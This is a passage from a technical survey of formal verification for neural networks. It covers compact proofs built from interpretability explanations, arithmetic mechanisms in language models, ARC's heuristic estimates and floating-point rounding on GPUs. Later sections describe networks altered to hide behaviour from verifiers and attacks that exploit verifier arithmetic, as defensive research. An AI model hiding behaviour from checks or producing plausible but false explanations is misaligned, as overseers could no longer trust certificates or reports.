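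(w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ + w₄m₄) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄).

The denominator is always positive, so the answer is right if the numerator is positive for every wrong answer. Once the largest and last numbers are fixed, each term in the numerator depends on one number in the list, apart from small effects of position.

For the list 7, 12, 50, 30, the numerator is exactly halfway between the numerators for 7, 7, 50, 30 and 12, 12, 50, 30. If both of those are positive, the numerator for the original list is too. The program therefore needs to check only lists that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other value. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 such combinations, and the program assumes the worst order for each.

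A proof needs the explanation of the attention head to avoid going through the numbers three at a time. Numbers far below the largest get almost no attention, so the program can treat them as one group and assume that copying them does the most harm possible. It can also replace the 64 × 64 table of attention scores with a single pattern in which the score depends only on the number's size. That pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest in the table.

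Adding up the worst case for each part of a network can give a bound that is much too pessimistic. Suppose one part adds 5 to the margin when the largest number is 40 and subtracts 5 when it is 41, while another part does the reverse. The two always cancel, but adding their separate minimums gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this gap by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the minimums. In one of their proofs, this raises the proved accuracy from 75.8% to 83.2%.

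In all, they wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on the 151 networks. These are some of the average results:

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 1.1 trillion | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 98.45% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 83.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 2 million | 80.6% |
| Also simplify the direct path | 2 million | 63.7% |
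| Simplify both further | 2 million | 30.3% |

The 95.3% quoted in the background section appears to come from a different version of the paper, with different estimates of cost.

The last three simplifications lower the guarantee without noticeably reducing the work at this size, but they would make parts of the calculation grow more slowly for networks with a larger vocabulary. Gross and colleagues could not simplify the copying step in this way. They knew that the head copies, but not how it copies 64 different numbers through only 32 internal values, so they had to multiply out the matrices for that step in full in every proof.

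The savings would be much greater for longer lists. There are about 10³⁶ lists of 20 numbers. If a network for such lists worked in the same way, the proof that considers three numbers at a time would need only about 25 times as many operations as it does for lists of four, which is fewer than a billion in total. But the guarantee might be weaker, because the network's attention would be divided among more numbers.

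Although the theorem gives only a percentage, the program also identifies which groups passed. A user could treat those groups as the certified domain, or give more weight to the inputs that matter most. Gross told Filan that changing the weighting is easy but might make the bounds much worse.

### Structureless noise

The guarantees weaken because the explanation leaves part of the weights unexplained. After subtracting the main pattern from a weight matrix, a researcher usually finds many small numbers with no visible order, which Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. These numbers have little effect on most answers, but a proof must still allow for the possibility that they all push the output toward a wrong answer.

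Suppose 100 leftover terms each change a margin by 0.05, up or down. In the worst case they lower it by 5. If the signs were random and independent, the total would typically be about √100 × 0.05 = 0.5, and the chance of lowering the margin by 3 or more would be less than one in 60 million. A network with a margin of 3 would then almost certainly be right, but the worst-case bound can't prove it. Adding up the actual terms would show whether the network is right on one input. But the terms differ between inputs, and a compact proof is meant to avoid calculating them for every input.

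The problem is worse when matrices multiply each other. Start with a list of 100 numbers that are each 1 or −1, and multiply it by a 100 × 100 matrix whose entries are 0.1 or −0.1 in no particular pattern. Each result is a sum of 100 terms of size 0.1. It is typically about 1 in size, but a bound that ignores the signs gives 10. Further matrices of the same kind have the following effect:

| Matrices | Typical size of a result | Worst-case bound |
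|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,000 |

In the networks that Gross and colleagues call Max-of-K, the attention scores come from a product of four matrices. If a program multiplies the matrices out, the unexplained remainder is tiny. If it instead simplifies each matrix first and bounds the remainders separately, the error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proved accuracy is too low to be useful.

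Harrison's proofs for Intel's division algorithms also assume the largest possible error at every rounding. They succeed because a division involves only a few roundings, each with an error that is very small compared with what the division can tolerate, whereas even a small network has thousands of leftover terms.

### Modular addition

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied small networks that add modulo 59. There are only 59² = 3,481 input pairs, so a computer can run them all and verify that the networks get every one right. Yip and colleagues asked whether an explanation could provide a bound without running every pair.

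Other researchers had already found that such networks place numbers on circles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The average of the two points is in the direction of 210°, and doubling that angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The method fails when the numbers are opposite each other, like 9 and 3, because their average is the centre of the clock and has no direction. The networks use several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not nearly opposite on the others.

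Nobody had explained how the network's ReLU neurons double the angle. Yip and colleagues found that together they approximate an integral,

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2s − kc),

taken over a full turn. Here k sets the circle, s = k(a + b)/2 is the angle of the averaged point, and c is a possible answer. The right side is largest when kc equals k(a + b), which is when c is the correct sum. Each neuron stands for a rectangle under the curve being integrated. One of its weights fixes the angle φ at which it samples the curve, and another fixes the rectangle's width.

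This explanation leads to an error bound. The curve's slope never exceeds 2 in absolute value, so at a distance x from the sampled point, the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most 2x. Adding up these errors takes one short calculation per neuron, which covers every a, b and c.

For the network they examined most closely, the bound on the relative error was between 48% and 70%, depending on the circle, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. Any bound below 100% shows that the explanation captures something real, but these bounds are much too loose to prove that the answers are right. Yip and colleagues attribute part of the gap to errors that cancel between neighbouring rectangles, which they could not calculate efficiently. Their bound also covers only this layer of neurons, so it doesn't give an accuracy for the whole network.

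### Combining permutations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) obtained a stronger result on a less familiar task in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They trained 100 networks to identify the single shuffle of five cards that has the same effect as two given shuffles done one after the other, and proved a minimum accuracy for each network. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, so there are 120² = 14,400 possible inputs.

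Their program first uses the explanation to build an idealized version of the network. This version is perfectly symmetrical, so the correct answer has the same margin for every pair of shuffles, and the program can find that margin by running the idealized network on a single pair. The program then bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones. Wherever the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also be right.

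The Pentium 4 proof also connected an abstract algorithm to a real circuit. The circuit had to follow the algorithm exactly, whereas a network can deviate from its algorithm as long as the difference stays within the margin.

The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running every input. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and proved nothing for roughly half. Many of the networks in that half did not fit the explanation, for example because they lacked some of the neurons it requires. Among the 55 networks without such a known mismatch, the average proved accuracy was 91.7%.

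Two earlier groups had published different explanations of networks trained on this task. Wu and colleagues turned one of them into a proof, which gave a bound of 0% for every network. Supporters of that explanation had tested it by changing the networks' internal values and seeing how the answers changed. Wu and colleagues repeated those tests on a network that the explanation could not fit, and the results still supported the explanation. A tight bound is therefore better evidence for an explanation than such experiments. A loose bound is weaker evidence against one, because the fault may lie in how someone turned the explanation into a proof.

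Proofs can therefore be useful tests of explanations even when running the network on every input would be easy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess how accurate and simple an explanation is, however researchers found it.

### Proofs without a handwritten explanation

So far, someone has had to work out a new proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate proofs automatically. A crosscoder is a network trained to describe another network's internal values at all layers with one short list of active features. The proof treats this description as the explanation and bounds the description's error at each layer.

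The error at one layer affects the next. If a layer can stretch a difference by a factor of at most K, and the description adds a new error t, the bounds follow

εₙ ≤ Kεₙ₋₁ + t.

With K = 2, t = 0.1 and a first error of 0.1, the bound is 0.3 after two layers, 0.7 after three and more than 100 after ten. In experiments with a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the method gave a meaningful bound within a single layer but not for the whole model.

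Part of the error comes from features that affect the same neuron. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in the quality of the description. This makes the bound easier to calculate, but the method is still far from proving anything about the model's answers.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use bound propagation to check descriptions of this kind one layer at a time. For the language model GPT-2, they bound the difference between the model's internal values and the description over a region that contains rewordings of a given sentence. The gap grows in later layers. Retraining the description at one layer with the verifier in mind cut the proved bound by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay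 among the strongest under rewording. The verifiers they used can't yet handle the full model.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly extends observations about attention from one input to a region around it. For an algorithmic task, these results have the same limitations as proofs of local robustness.

### How language models add and multiply

Researchers have found quite different mechanisms for arithmetic in language models. Much of their evidence comes from patching, which replaces an internal value with the one from another calculation to see how the answer changes.

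Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models with six to eight billion parameters represent a number by its position on a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle of 10 gives the last digit, and the circle of 2 shows whether the number is odd or even. By this account, the models add two numbers by combining their angles, much like the small networks for modular addition. Patching in values calculated from this description recovered much of the effect of the models' real values. The description worked less well for multiplying by 1.5, so the models may represent numbers in other ways too.

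In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked at individual neurons and found a "bag of heuristics". For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and the correct answer ends up with the highest logit because many of them raise it. They found the same mechanism in addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to reproduce most of a model's behaviour, and simple rules matched 91% of these neurons. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

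*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that symbolic sums, program code and word problems share a compact set of such neurons.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found a more orderly arrangement, in which separate groups of neurons produced the hundreds, tens and units. When they ran 347 + 231 with the units group's values taken from 261 + 512, the answer changed from 578 to 573, with only the last digit coming from the other sum. Such replacements produced the intended answer in 7.5% to 68.5% of cases, depending on the model, operation and digit. Their main experiments avoided carries, which make the digits of a sum depend on one another.

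These findings don't necessarily conflict. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 implements a simple heuristic, and it is also part of a circular representation of numbers that repeats every ten. But none of the accounts gives a rule that determines the model's answer on every input.

Small networks trained only on arithmetic come closer. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 of them on numbers of 5 to 15 digits, with extra examples of long carries. Of these, 29 each made fewer than ten mistakes on a million test questions.

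The accurate addition networks sort the columns into three types. A column whose digits add up to 10 or more always produces a carry, and one that adds up to 8 or less never does. If the digits add up to 9, the column produces a carry only if it receives one. In 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens both add up to 9, so the carry from 5 + 8 passes through both and gives 1003. Carry-lookahead adders, which are common in hardware, use the same three types.

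Quirke and colleagues found the same arrangement of steps in all 27 accurate networks that could add. In one of them, keeping only the parts the researchers had identified preserved 94% of the accuracy, while keeping the same number of random parts preserved none. This is strong evidence for the algorithm, but it doesn't prove that the networks carry it out on every input. An error rate of ten in a million would mean 100,000 wrong answers across the ten billion pairs of five-digit numbers.

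### What a proof could show without a single algorithm

A model that gets some inputs wrong can't be proved exact, however well anyone understands it. The best of Kantamneni and Tegmark's three models correctly answered 98.0% of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Testing it on every sum already proves that figure, at least for the prompt they used. These models date from 2021 to 2024, and current ones are much more accurate, but we can't tell from a higher score whether a model uses one general method.

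A collection of heuristics could in principle be exact. Suppose that when a model computes 226 − 68, one neuron adds 1 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, a second does the same for numbers from 130 to 160, and a third for numbers ending in 8. The correct answer, 158, gets 3 and every other number gets at most 2, so the margin is 1. To prove that the model subtracts correctly, one would have to show that for every pair of numbers, the active heuristics favor the right answer by a larger margin than the rest of the network can overturn.

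This resembles case splitting in hardware. The proof would need a complete list of heuristics and a bound on everything else, rather than a single algorithm. None of these studies provides either. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues identified explain most of the behaviour, but a proof would have to assume the worst about the remainder. Because many heuristics each contribute a little, the margins may also be small compared with that remainder.

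### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the Max-of-K project, regards provable guarantees for large networks as unworkable in the long run. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard, because a proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between parts, including accidental ones. Proving that something has no structure is often extremely difficult. For example, the digits of π look random, and about a tenth of them seem to be zeros, but nobody has proved that this proportion holds in the long run.

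ARC proposes heuristic explanations instead. A heuristic explanation gives a best guess, calculated on the assumption that the only structure is what someone has pointed out. For π, the guess is one tenth. For the 100 leftover terms in the earlier example, it would be a total near zero. If someone later discovers a pattern in the terms, the estimate changes.

For the Max-of-K networks, Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic estimate that roughly follows the proof with three numbers at a time. It approximates the error terms instead of bounding them as the proof does, and its results are much closer to the true accuracies than the proved minimums are.

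ARC also suggests measuring how much an explanation leaves to chance. Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of eight inputs. Without an explanation, this is like 256 coin tosses all coming up heads, or 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, reduces the total to about 107 bits, including one bit for the observation. Noticing that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other half explains every output, so the total is only the 23 bits for that observation. In this case the best explanation is also a proof, but ARC doesn't require explanations to be proofs.

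Such an estimate can be badly wrong if it misses some structure. Assuming that the Pentium's table lookups were equally likely gave a failure rate far above the true one, and missed structure can just as easily make an estimate too optimistic.

An estimate of average accuracy also cannot support a claim of exactness. The bug in Centaur's adder affected one pair of operands, so even an excellent estimate of its accuracy would have been indistinguishable from 100%. A good estimate may be more useful than a valid but very loose bound when a network only has to be right nearly always, but a user who needs every answer to be right still needs a proof.

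Gross agrees that noise is the main obstacle, but he told Filan that he had not yet met anything that looked like a fundamental barrier to scaling up the proofs. Projects he was advising aimed to fine-tune networks so that terms with no useful effect become small enough to ignore in a proof. Other terms are harder to remove because they are noise for one calculation but useful for another. For these, he suggests replacing arrangements that work only on average with systematic ones whose interactions are easy to bound.

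He also argues that proofs give automated research a target that is hard to cheat. An AI system that labels all the neurons in a network may produce plausible but wrong labels. If it has to produce a short proof with a tight bound, people can check the result without trusting the system.

The evidence so far supports ARC's view of large networks. The crosscoder proofs, on which Gross also worked, gave no meaningful bound for a whole 33-million-parameter model. But Gross's proposal to change the network has a precedent. Intel's repair of the Pentium's table made a difficult proof unnecessary. Fine-tuning away the noise could similarly simplify a proof, although the certificate would then apply only to the altered network.

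## Proofs about the arithmetic the network runs in

Even a tight bound on a network's errors can fail in practice if the proof treats every sum and product as exact. The computer running the network has to round most of them, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions.

### The order of addition

This example uses three float32 numbers, 16,777,216 (2²⁴), 1 and −16,777,216. Float32 has 24 significant binary digits, so it can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴ but not the next one, 16,777,217.

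| Order | First step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 | 16,777,217, which rounds to 16,777,216 | 0 |
| (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 | 0 | 1 |

The processor rounds every addition correctly in both orders, so IEEE 754 permits both results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives examples in float32 and bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about the same range as float32 but only 8 bits of precision.

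A graphics processor (GPU) adds a long list of numbers by dividing it among groups of processors and then combining their subtotals. The software often chooses how to divide the list based on the amount of work. Companies that run language models process many users' requests in one batch, so the same calculation can add its numbers in a different order depending on what else is in the batch, as *LLM-42* (2026) explains. The small differences in the result pass through later layers and can eventually change the model's output, even when its settings stay the same. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) describes a GPU program in which the batch size determines how many parts a sum is split into.

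Software can also keep the order fixed. According to *DiFR* (2025), doing so for every batch size removes much of the variation on one type of GPU, but real deployments often mix GPU types and software. In some models, each token goes to only a few of many subnetworks, and the other requests in a batch can affect which ones. A change of subnetwork could have a much larger effect than a rounding error.

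### Certificates that fail in practice

Jia and Rinard (2020) gave an early demonstration with ordinary trained networks in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They trained image classifiers to resist small changes to a picture and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed to find a counterexample whenever one exists. For some pictures, MIPVerify reported that no permitted change could alter the label, but Jia and Rinard found one that did when they ran the network in PyTorch, a widely used software library. They searched where the network's margin was smaller than its rounding errors, and they repeated the search for several PyTorch methods of calculating the same layer because each method rounds differently.

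*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack on the arithmetic of the verifier MIPVerify. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), the attack exploits numerical errors in the optimization software that MIPVerify relies on. When Szász and colleagues repeated the attack on other verifiers, it succeeded only against those that use such software, and verifiers based purely on bound propagation detected it.

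Szász and colleagues then showed that bound propagation has a different weakness. Even if a verifier accounts for its own rounding, its bounds are only guaranteed to contain the values the network would have in exact arithmetic. The running network's values can fall outside those bounds because its computer may use a different precision or add in a different order. Computing the bounds without rounding wouldn't help, because they would still be bounds on the exact-arithmetic values.

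To test this, they altered a classifier of handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on the precision or on the order of addition. One version labeled 98.11% of the test pictures correctly when a GPU processed them ten at a time in PyTorch, but only 0.11% when the same GPU processed them one at a time. They tried eight verifiers, some in several configurations, and each missed at least two of the hidden behaviours. One of those two did not appear in any of the eight computing environments they tested, although some orders of addition would trigger it.

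An ordinary network is unlikely to change so drastically by accident, but these results matter to anyone who relies on a certificate for a network from an untrusted source. And Jia and Rinard produced their failures without tampering with the weights.

The general remedy is to prove the property for the arithmetic the network will use. Intel's engineers verified the Pentium 4's actual RTL instead of an idealized divider for a similar reason. Szász and colleagues show that ordinary interval bounds are valid for a running network if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of additions as the network. If the order can vary, the verifier needs the order that gives the most extreme result. Simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find that order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard.

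A proof can avoid this problem by covering every order. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do this in two ways for the small networks whose weights a language model wrote.

### Proving that nothing is rounded

If no operation in a network needs rounding, the order of additions can't change the result. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no rounding is needed, one layer at a time. They find a unit, such as 1/4, that every product and constant in the layer is a whole multiple of. Then they add up the absolute values of all the terms. If the total is at most 2²⁴ units for every allowed input, float32 calculates the layer exactly.

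Take a neuron that computes 0.75x₁ − 2.5x₂ + 1.25, where x₁ and x₂ are whole numbers from 0 to 9. All the terms are multiples of 1/4:

| Term | In quarters | Largest absolute value, in quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75x₁ | 3x₁ | 27 |
| −2.5x₂ | −10x₂ | 90 |
| 1.25 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | | 122 |

Whatever order the computer adds the terms in, each intermediate result is a whole number of quarters between −122 and 122. Float32 can represent all of these exactly, so the computer never rounds. The neuron's output is still a whole number of quarters after ReLU, so the same argument works for the next layer, though it may need a smaller unit if that layer's weights are also fractions.

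The condition uses absolute values because a small result can come from large intermediate ones. In the example with 16,777,216, the exact total is 1, but the absolute values add up to 33,554,433, which is above the limit.

The maze network's totals grow with every step, but all the other networks that Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified in this way stay well below the limit:

| Network | Largest total in any layer, in units | Share of the limit |
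|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 1,279 | 0.01% |
| Shortest paths | 8,197 | 0.05% |
| Luhn check | 44,405 | 0.3% |
| Routing | 131,072 | 0.8% |
| Day of the week | 1,297,920 | 7.7% |
| Highest among the 30 new specifications | 2,105,344 | 12.5% |

Testing these networks on every input in float32 proves them correct for every order of addition. Under the same condition, certificates from whole-number arithmetic, such as the one covering the 145 states of the Luhn check, also hold for the network as it runs.

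The theorem assumes that each multiplication and addition uses IEEE float32 or a wider format, rounds to nearest, and keeps very small results instead of replacing them with zero. Several common ways of making networks faster break these assumptions. Some settings convert numbers to a 16-bit format or to TF32, NVIDIA's format with 11 significant binary digits. Others use a shortcut that produces different intermediate values when computing a convolution, a layer that applies the same weights at every position of an image.

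In float16, the shortest-path network can output a wrong distance after a single edge. If that edge has length 5, the network's value should fall from 4,096 to 4,091, but float16 can hold only even numbers between 2,048 and 4,096. Rounding to nearest gives 4,092, so the network outputs a distance of 4 instead of 5.

The maze network fails later because its totals grow gradually. In a corridor of 40 cells, one total grows by 3 at each step. The first multiple of 3 that float16 can't represent exactly is 2,049, or 3 × 683, and the network's errors begin at step 684. In bfloat16 the first is 261, or 3 × 87, and the errors begin at step 88. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had predicted failures between steps 512 and 700 in float16 and between 64 and 90 in bfloat16, but worked out the exact cause only after seeing the results. The sum of the terms' absolute values grows by at most 12 per step, so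 the proof for float32 covers 2²⁴/12 steps, or about 1.39 million.

### Bounding the rounding error

Many weights don't fit on a convenient grid. The closest float32 number to 0.01 is 5,368,709 × 2⁻²⁹. Multiplying it by 5 gives 26,843,545 × 2⁻²⁹, which float32 has to round because 26,843,545 is odd and above 2²⁴.

For such networks, Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculate how large the total rounding error can get. Rounding changes the exact result of each float32 operation by at most one part in 2²⁴, unless the result is extremely large or small. When a neuron adds n terms, each term passes through at most n roundings, whatever the order of addition. The error is therefore at most about n/2²⁴ times the sum of the terms' absolute values. The exact factor, called γ, is nu/(1 − nu), where u is 2⁻²⁴.

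A later layer also receives the errors of the layer before it. If h is the previous layer's exact output and εₗ₋₁ the bound on its error, then the bound for the current layer is

εₗ = |W|εₗ₋₁ + γ(|W|(|h| + εₗ₋₁) + |b|).

Here W contains the weights, b contains the constants, and the vertical bars replace every number with its absolute value. The part before the plus sign is the old error carried through the weights, and the rest is the new rounding error.

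Suppose each neuron in the first layer adds 100 terms whose absolute values total at most 50. Its rounding error is then at most 50 × 100/2²⁴, or about 0.0003. A neuron in the next layer also adds 100 terms, with weights whose absolute values total 20. The first layer's errors can change its sum by up to 20 × 0.0003 = 0.006. The absolute values of its terms total at most 20 × 50 = 1,000, so its own rounding can add another 1,000 × 100/2²⁴, or about 0.006. If the exact output is more than 0.012 from the value that separates two answers, the network gives the same answer as it would in exact arithmetic.

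The network that reads Roman numerals passes this test easily. Its output is within 0.0088 of the correct whole number, including all rounding error, and any error below 0.5 would still round to the right answer. The income tax network has a smaller margin. In exact arithmetic it is within about 2 cents of the correct tax, but rounding can add up to $1.88, so it is guaranteed only to within $1.90.

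Most of that loss comes from a constant of −30, which the network's first layer uses to choose between the schedules for single and joint filers and which another term cancels. The network measures income in units of $100,000, and float32 numbers near 30 are about 0.0000019 apart, or 19 cents of income. Smaller differences disappear when the network adds 30 to its other terms, and subtracting 30 afterwards can't restore them. A test of every whole-dollar income up to $2 million, in PyTorch's usual order, found errors of at most 18 cents. The proof gives a much larger figure because it assumes the worst rounding and covers every order.

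The bound would usually be too loose for a deep network. In the example, each layer can multiply the error from the previous layer by 20, because the calculation assumes that none of the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues had the same problem with structureless noise.

### Margins large enough to absorb changes

A language model with dozens of layers needs another way to limit the error. Mohsenvand proved a theorem that covers logit changes from any source. If no logit changes by more than τ, and the correct token's margin over every other token is greater than 2τ, the network still chooses the correct token. The factor of 2 is necessary because the correct logit may fall by τ while a wrong one rises by τ. With a margin of 3.1, for example, logit changes of less than 1.55 can't alter the answer.

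Rounding errors don't build up over a long calculation in Sketchpad, because only the chosen symbols pass from one step to the next.

Mohsenvand trained Sketchpad's model to have large margins, and stopped only when every view had a margin of at least 3. He then ran the certificate with the same files and 16-bit arithmetic that Sketchpad uses in a laptop's web browser. The smallest margin was 3.02, for 5 + 6 with no carry, compared with 3.96 in 32-bit arithmetic on a server. With a margin of 3.02, changing each of the model's logits by less than 1.51 would not change its answer.

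The certificate tests one view at a time, but Sketchpad can process up to 32 views in a batch. Mohsenvand put all 2,446 views into random batches of 2, 4 and 32 and measured what changed:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Smallest margin for a single view | 3.02 |
| Largest change in any logit | 1.09 |
| Largest change in any margin | 0.64 |

Twice 1.09 is 2.18, so the smallest margin was large enough for every batch he tried. The margins changed less than the logits, probably because the correct logit and its competitors often moved in the same direction.

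These batches are only a sample, as Mohsenvand points out. A view can share a batch of 32 with about 10⁷¹ different sets of other views, and he has not proved that τ stays below 1.51 for all of them. The claim that Sketchpad is always right when it processes views in batches therefore depends partly on testing. Processing one view at a time, exactly as the certificate does, would avoid this but would be slower.

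Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, can cause much larger changes. In an earlier version of the model, 4-bit weights moved some margins from 9.4 to −8.9, taking the model from clearly right to clearly wrong. At least one logit must have moved by more than 9. A quantized network is a different network, so a certificate for the original doesn't reliably apply to it unless someone can bound the difference between the two.

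On a new GPU, Sketchpad by default rechecks only the 10% of each table with the smallest margins. This check makes sense if the new device changes all the logits slightly, but it could miss an error that affects only a view with a large margin, so the guarantee requires the full check.

*TAO* (2025) uses a similar mixture of proof and measurement to check whether someone else has run a network correctly. It accepts small differences, based on IEEE error bounds and errors measured in practice, instead of requiring identical bits.

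### Inside GPU matrix units

GPUs perform most of a network's multiplications in matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores and AMD calls matrix cores. Each unit multiplies several pairs of numbers and adds the products to a running total. IEEE 754 would require it to round after each multiply-add. Matrix units don't do this because the extra circuitry is expensive and most AI programs tolerate the errors, according to *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025).

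Instead, the unit usually lines up all the terms with the largest one, cuts off digits that extend too far to the right, and adds what is left. Suppose it adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 in the three-digit decimal format. If it keeps two decimal places, both small numbers become zero and the result is 1.00. If it keeps three, the sum is 1.008, which it must shorten to three digits. Truncation, which drops the extra digits, gives 1.00, and rounding to nearest gives 1.01.

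Manufacturers rarely document these details, so researchers infer them by giving the unit carefully chosen inputs. Khattak and Mikaitis examined 11 types of NVIDIA GPU. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, did the same for three generations of AMD designs. They found the following for float16 inputs and float32 results:

| GPU | Products added at once | Binary places kept after alignment | Final rounding |
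|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 4 | 23 | Truncation |
| NVIDIA A100 | 8 | 24 | Truncation |
| NVIDIA H100 and B200 | 16 | 25 | Truncation |
| AMD MI100 | 4 | All | To nearest |

Unlike the MI100, AMD's next generation treats extremely small float16 inputs as zero. Even on one chip, the arithmetic can depend on the instruction. The H100's native 8-bit arithmetic keeps only 13 binary places, but another instruction keeps 25 because it first converts the 8-bit inputs to float16. Matrix units for 64-bit numbers are more conventional, and those on the A100, H100 and B200 follow IEEE 754.

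The result can also depend on which factors the unit multiplied to get a product. On a V100, adding 2.25 and two copies of 2⁻²³ gives 2.25 + 2⁻²² if the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5, but 2.25 if it came from 1 × 2.25. In binary, the unit keeps 1.5 × 1.5 as 10.01, with two digits before the point. It stores 1 × 2.25 as 1.001 × 2¹, which shifts everything one place, so the unit drops the two small terms. A verifier therefore can't calculate this result from only the values and order of the terms.

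Khattak and Mikaitis wrote software models of these units and compared them with real GPUs on up to ten million random inputs, correcting a model whenever its results differed. Testing can't show that a model is exact, because sixteen pairs of 8-bit numbers alone have about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A user later found inputs for which the A100 and its model gave different results, which revealed that the A100 has a special rule for aligning extremely small numbers. Khattak and colleagues also found that the MI100 adds its float16 products exactly, although an earlier study reported that it keeps only three extra bits.

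*An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) describes three generations of NVIDIA's matrix multiplication units as logical formulas. An automatic prover can then look for inputs on which two possible designs would give different results, and running those inputs on the GPU shows which design is wrong. The formulas also allow proofs about the modeled arithmetic, but the only evidence that they match the chip comes from experiments. A manufacturer could prove the match from its RTL, and Intel already verifies similar units against reference models.

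If these models are right, the argument that nothing needs rounding can still hold for many matrix units. The inputs and weights must fit the short input format exactly, and the absolute values of the terms must total at most 2²⁴ units. A matrix unit that keeps at least 23 places then cuts off only zeros, so truncation and unusual orders of addition don't change the result. With the H100's 13 places, the corresponding limit would be 2¹⁴, or 16,384. The shortest-path network would not qualify with float16 inputs, because it has to pass values such as 4,091 from one round to the next, and float16 can't represent 4,091 exactly.

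### Rounding in GPU programs

Certifying a network also requires showing that the program running on the GPU performs the intended calculation. Recent proofs in the theorem prover Lean often leave out rounding. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026) treats floating-point values as real numbers, and *LARK* (2026) tests floating-point behaviour but doesn't prove it. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) can interpret a network in exact or floating-point arithmetic, but leaves the GPU programs unverified.

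Including floating-point details in a proof can expose small differences. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026), an AI model wrote a ReLU that is correct for all real numbers. But floating-point formats also have a negative zero, which the program returned unchanged where the specification required positive zero. The checker rejected the program, and the model corrected it.

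A proof can also establish when two ways of calculating a sum give identical bits. *Deciding Scale Placement in MXFP4 Dot Products with Integer Arithmetic* (2026) does this for a format that stores numbers in four bits and shares one scale across each block. A program can apply the scale to every product or only to the total. For one block of 32 products, scaling each product and adding from left to right gave infinity, while scaling the total gave about 3.3 × 10³⁸.

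The proof gives a condition under which the two methods always agree. In tests on an NVIDIA GPU, they agreed on all 65,536 random blocks that met the condition and differed on 99.8% of blocks that didn't. None of the random blocks came close to the point where the first difference occurs, so these tests could not have located that point.

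## Specifications, proof checkers and changing designs

A correct proof can still miss a bug if the specification is wrong or if the surrounding system breaks one of the proof's assumptions. The program that checked the proof may also have a bug, and the design may change after the proof is finished. Intel ran into several of these problems when it used formal verification as the main way to check part of the Core i7 processor.

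### Replacing tests with proofs

Intel had used proofs on most of its processors for about ten years, but usually in addition to full testing. Kaivola and colleagues explain that this made proofs seem hardly worth the effort, because careful testing finds most bugs first. A little formal verification then finds nothing new, and a thorough effort finds only a few more bugs.

Dividing the work between proofs and tests doesn't save much work either. In coverage-driven testing, testers list every interesting situation they can think of and generate random inputs until they have reached nearly all of them. They hope the same inputs will also reach situations nobody thought of. If they skip the situations that a proof already covers, they have less reason to think the tests reach the unforeseen ones.

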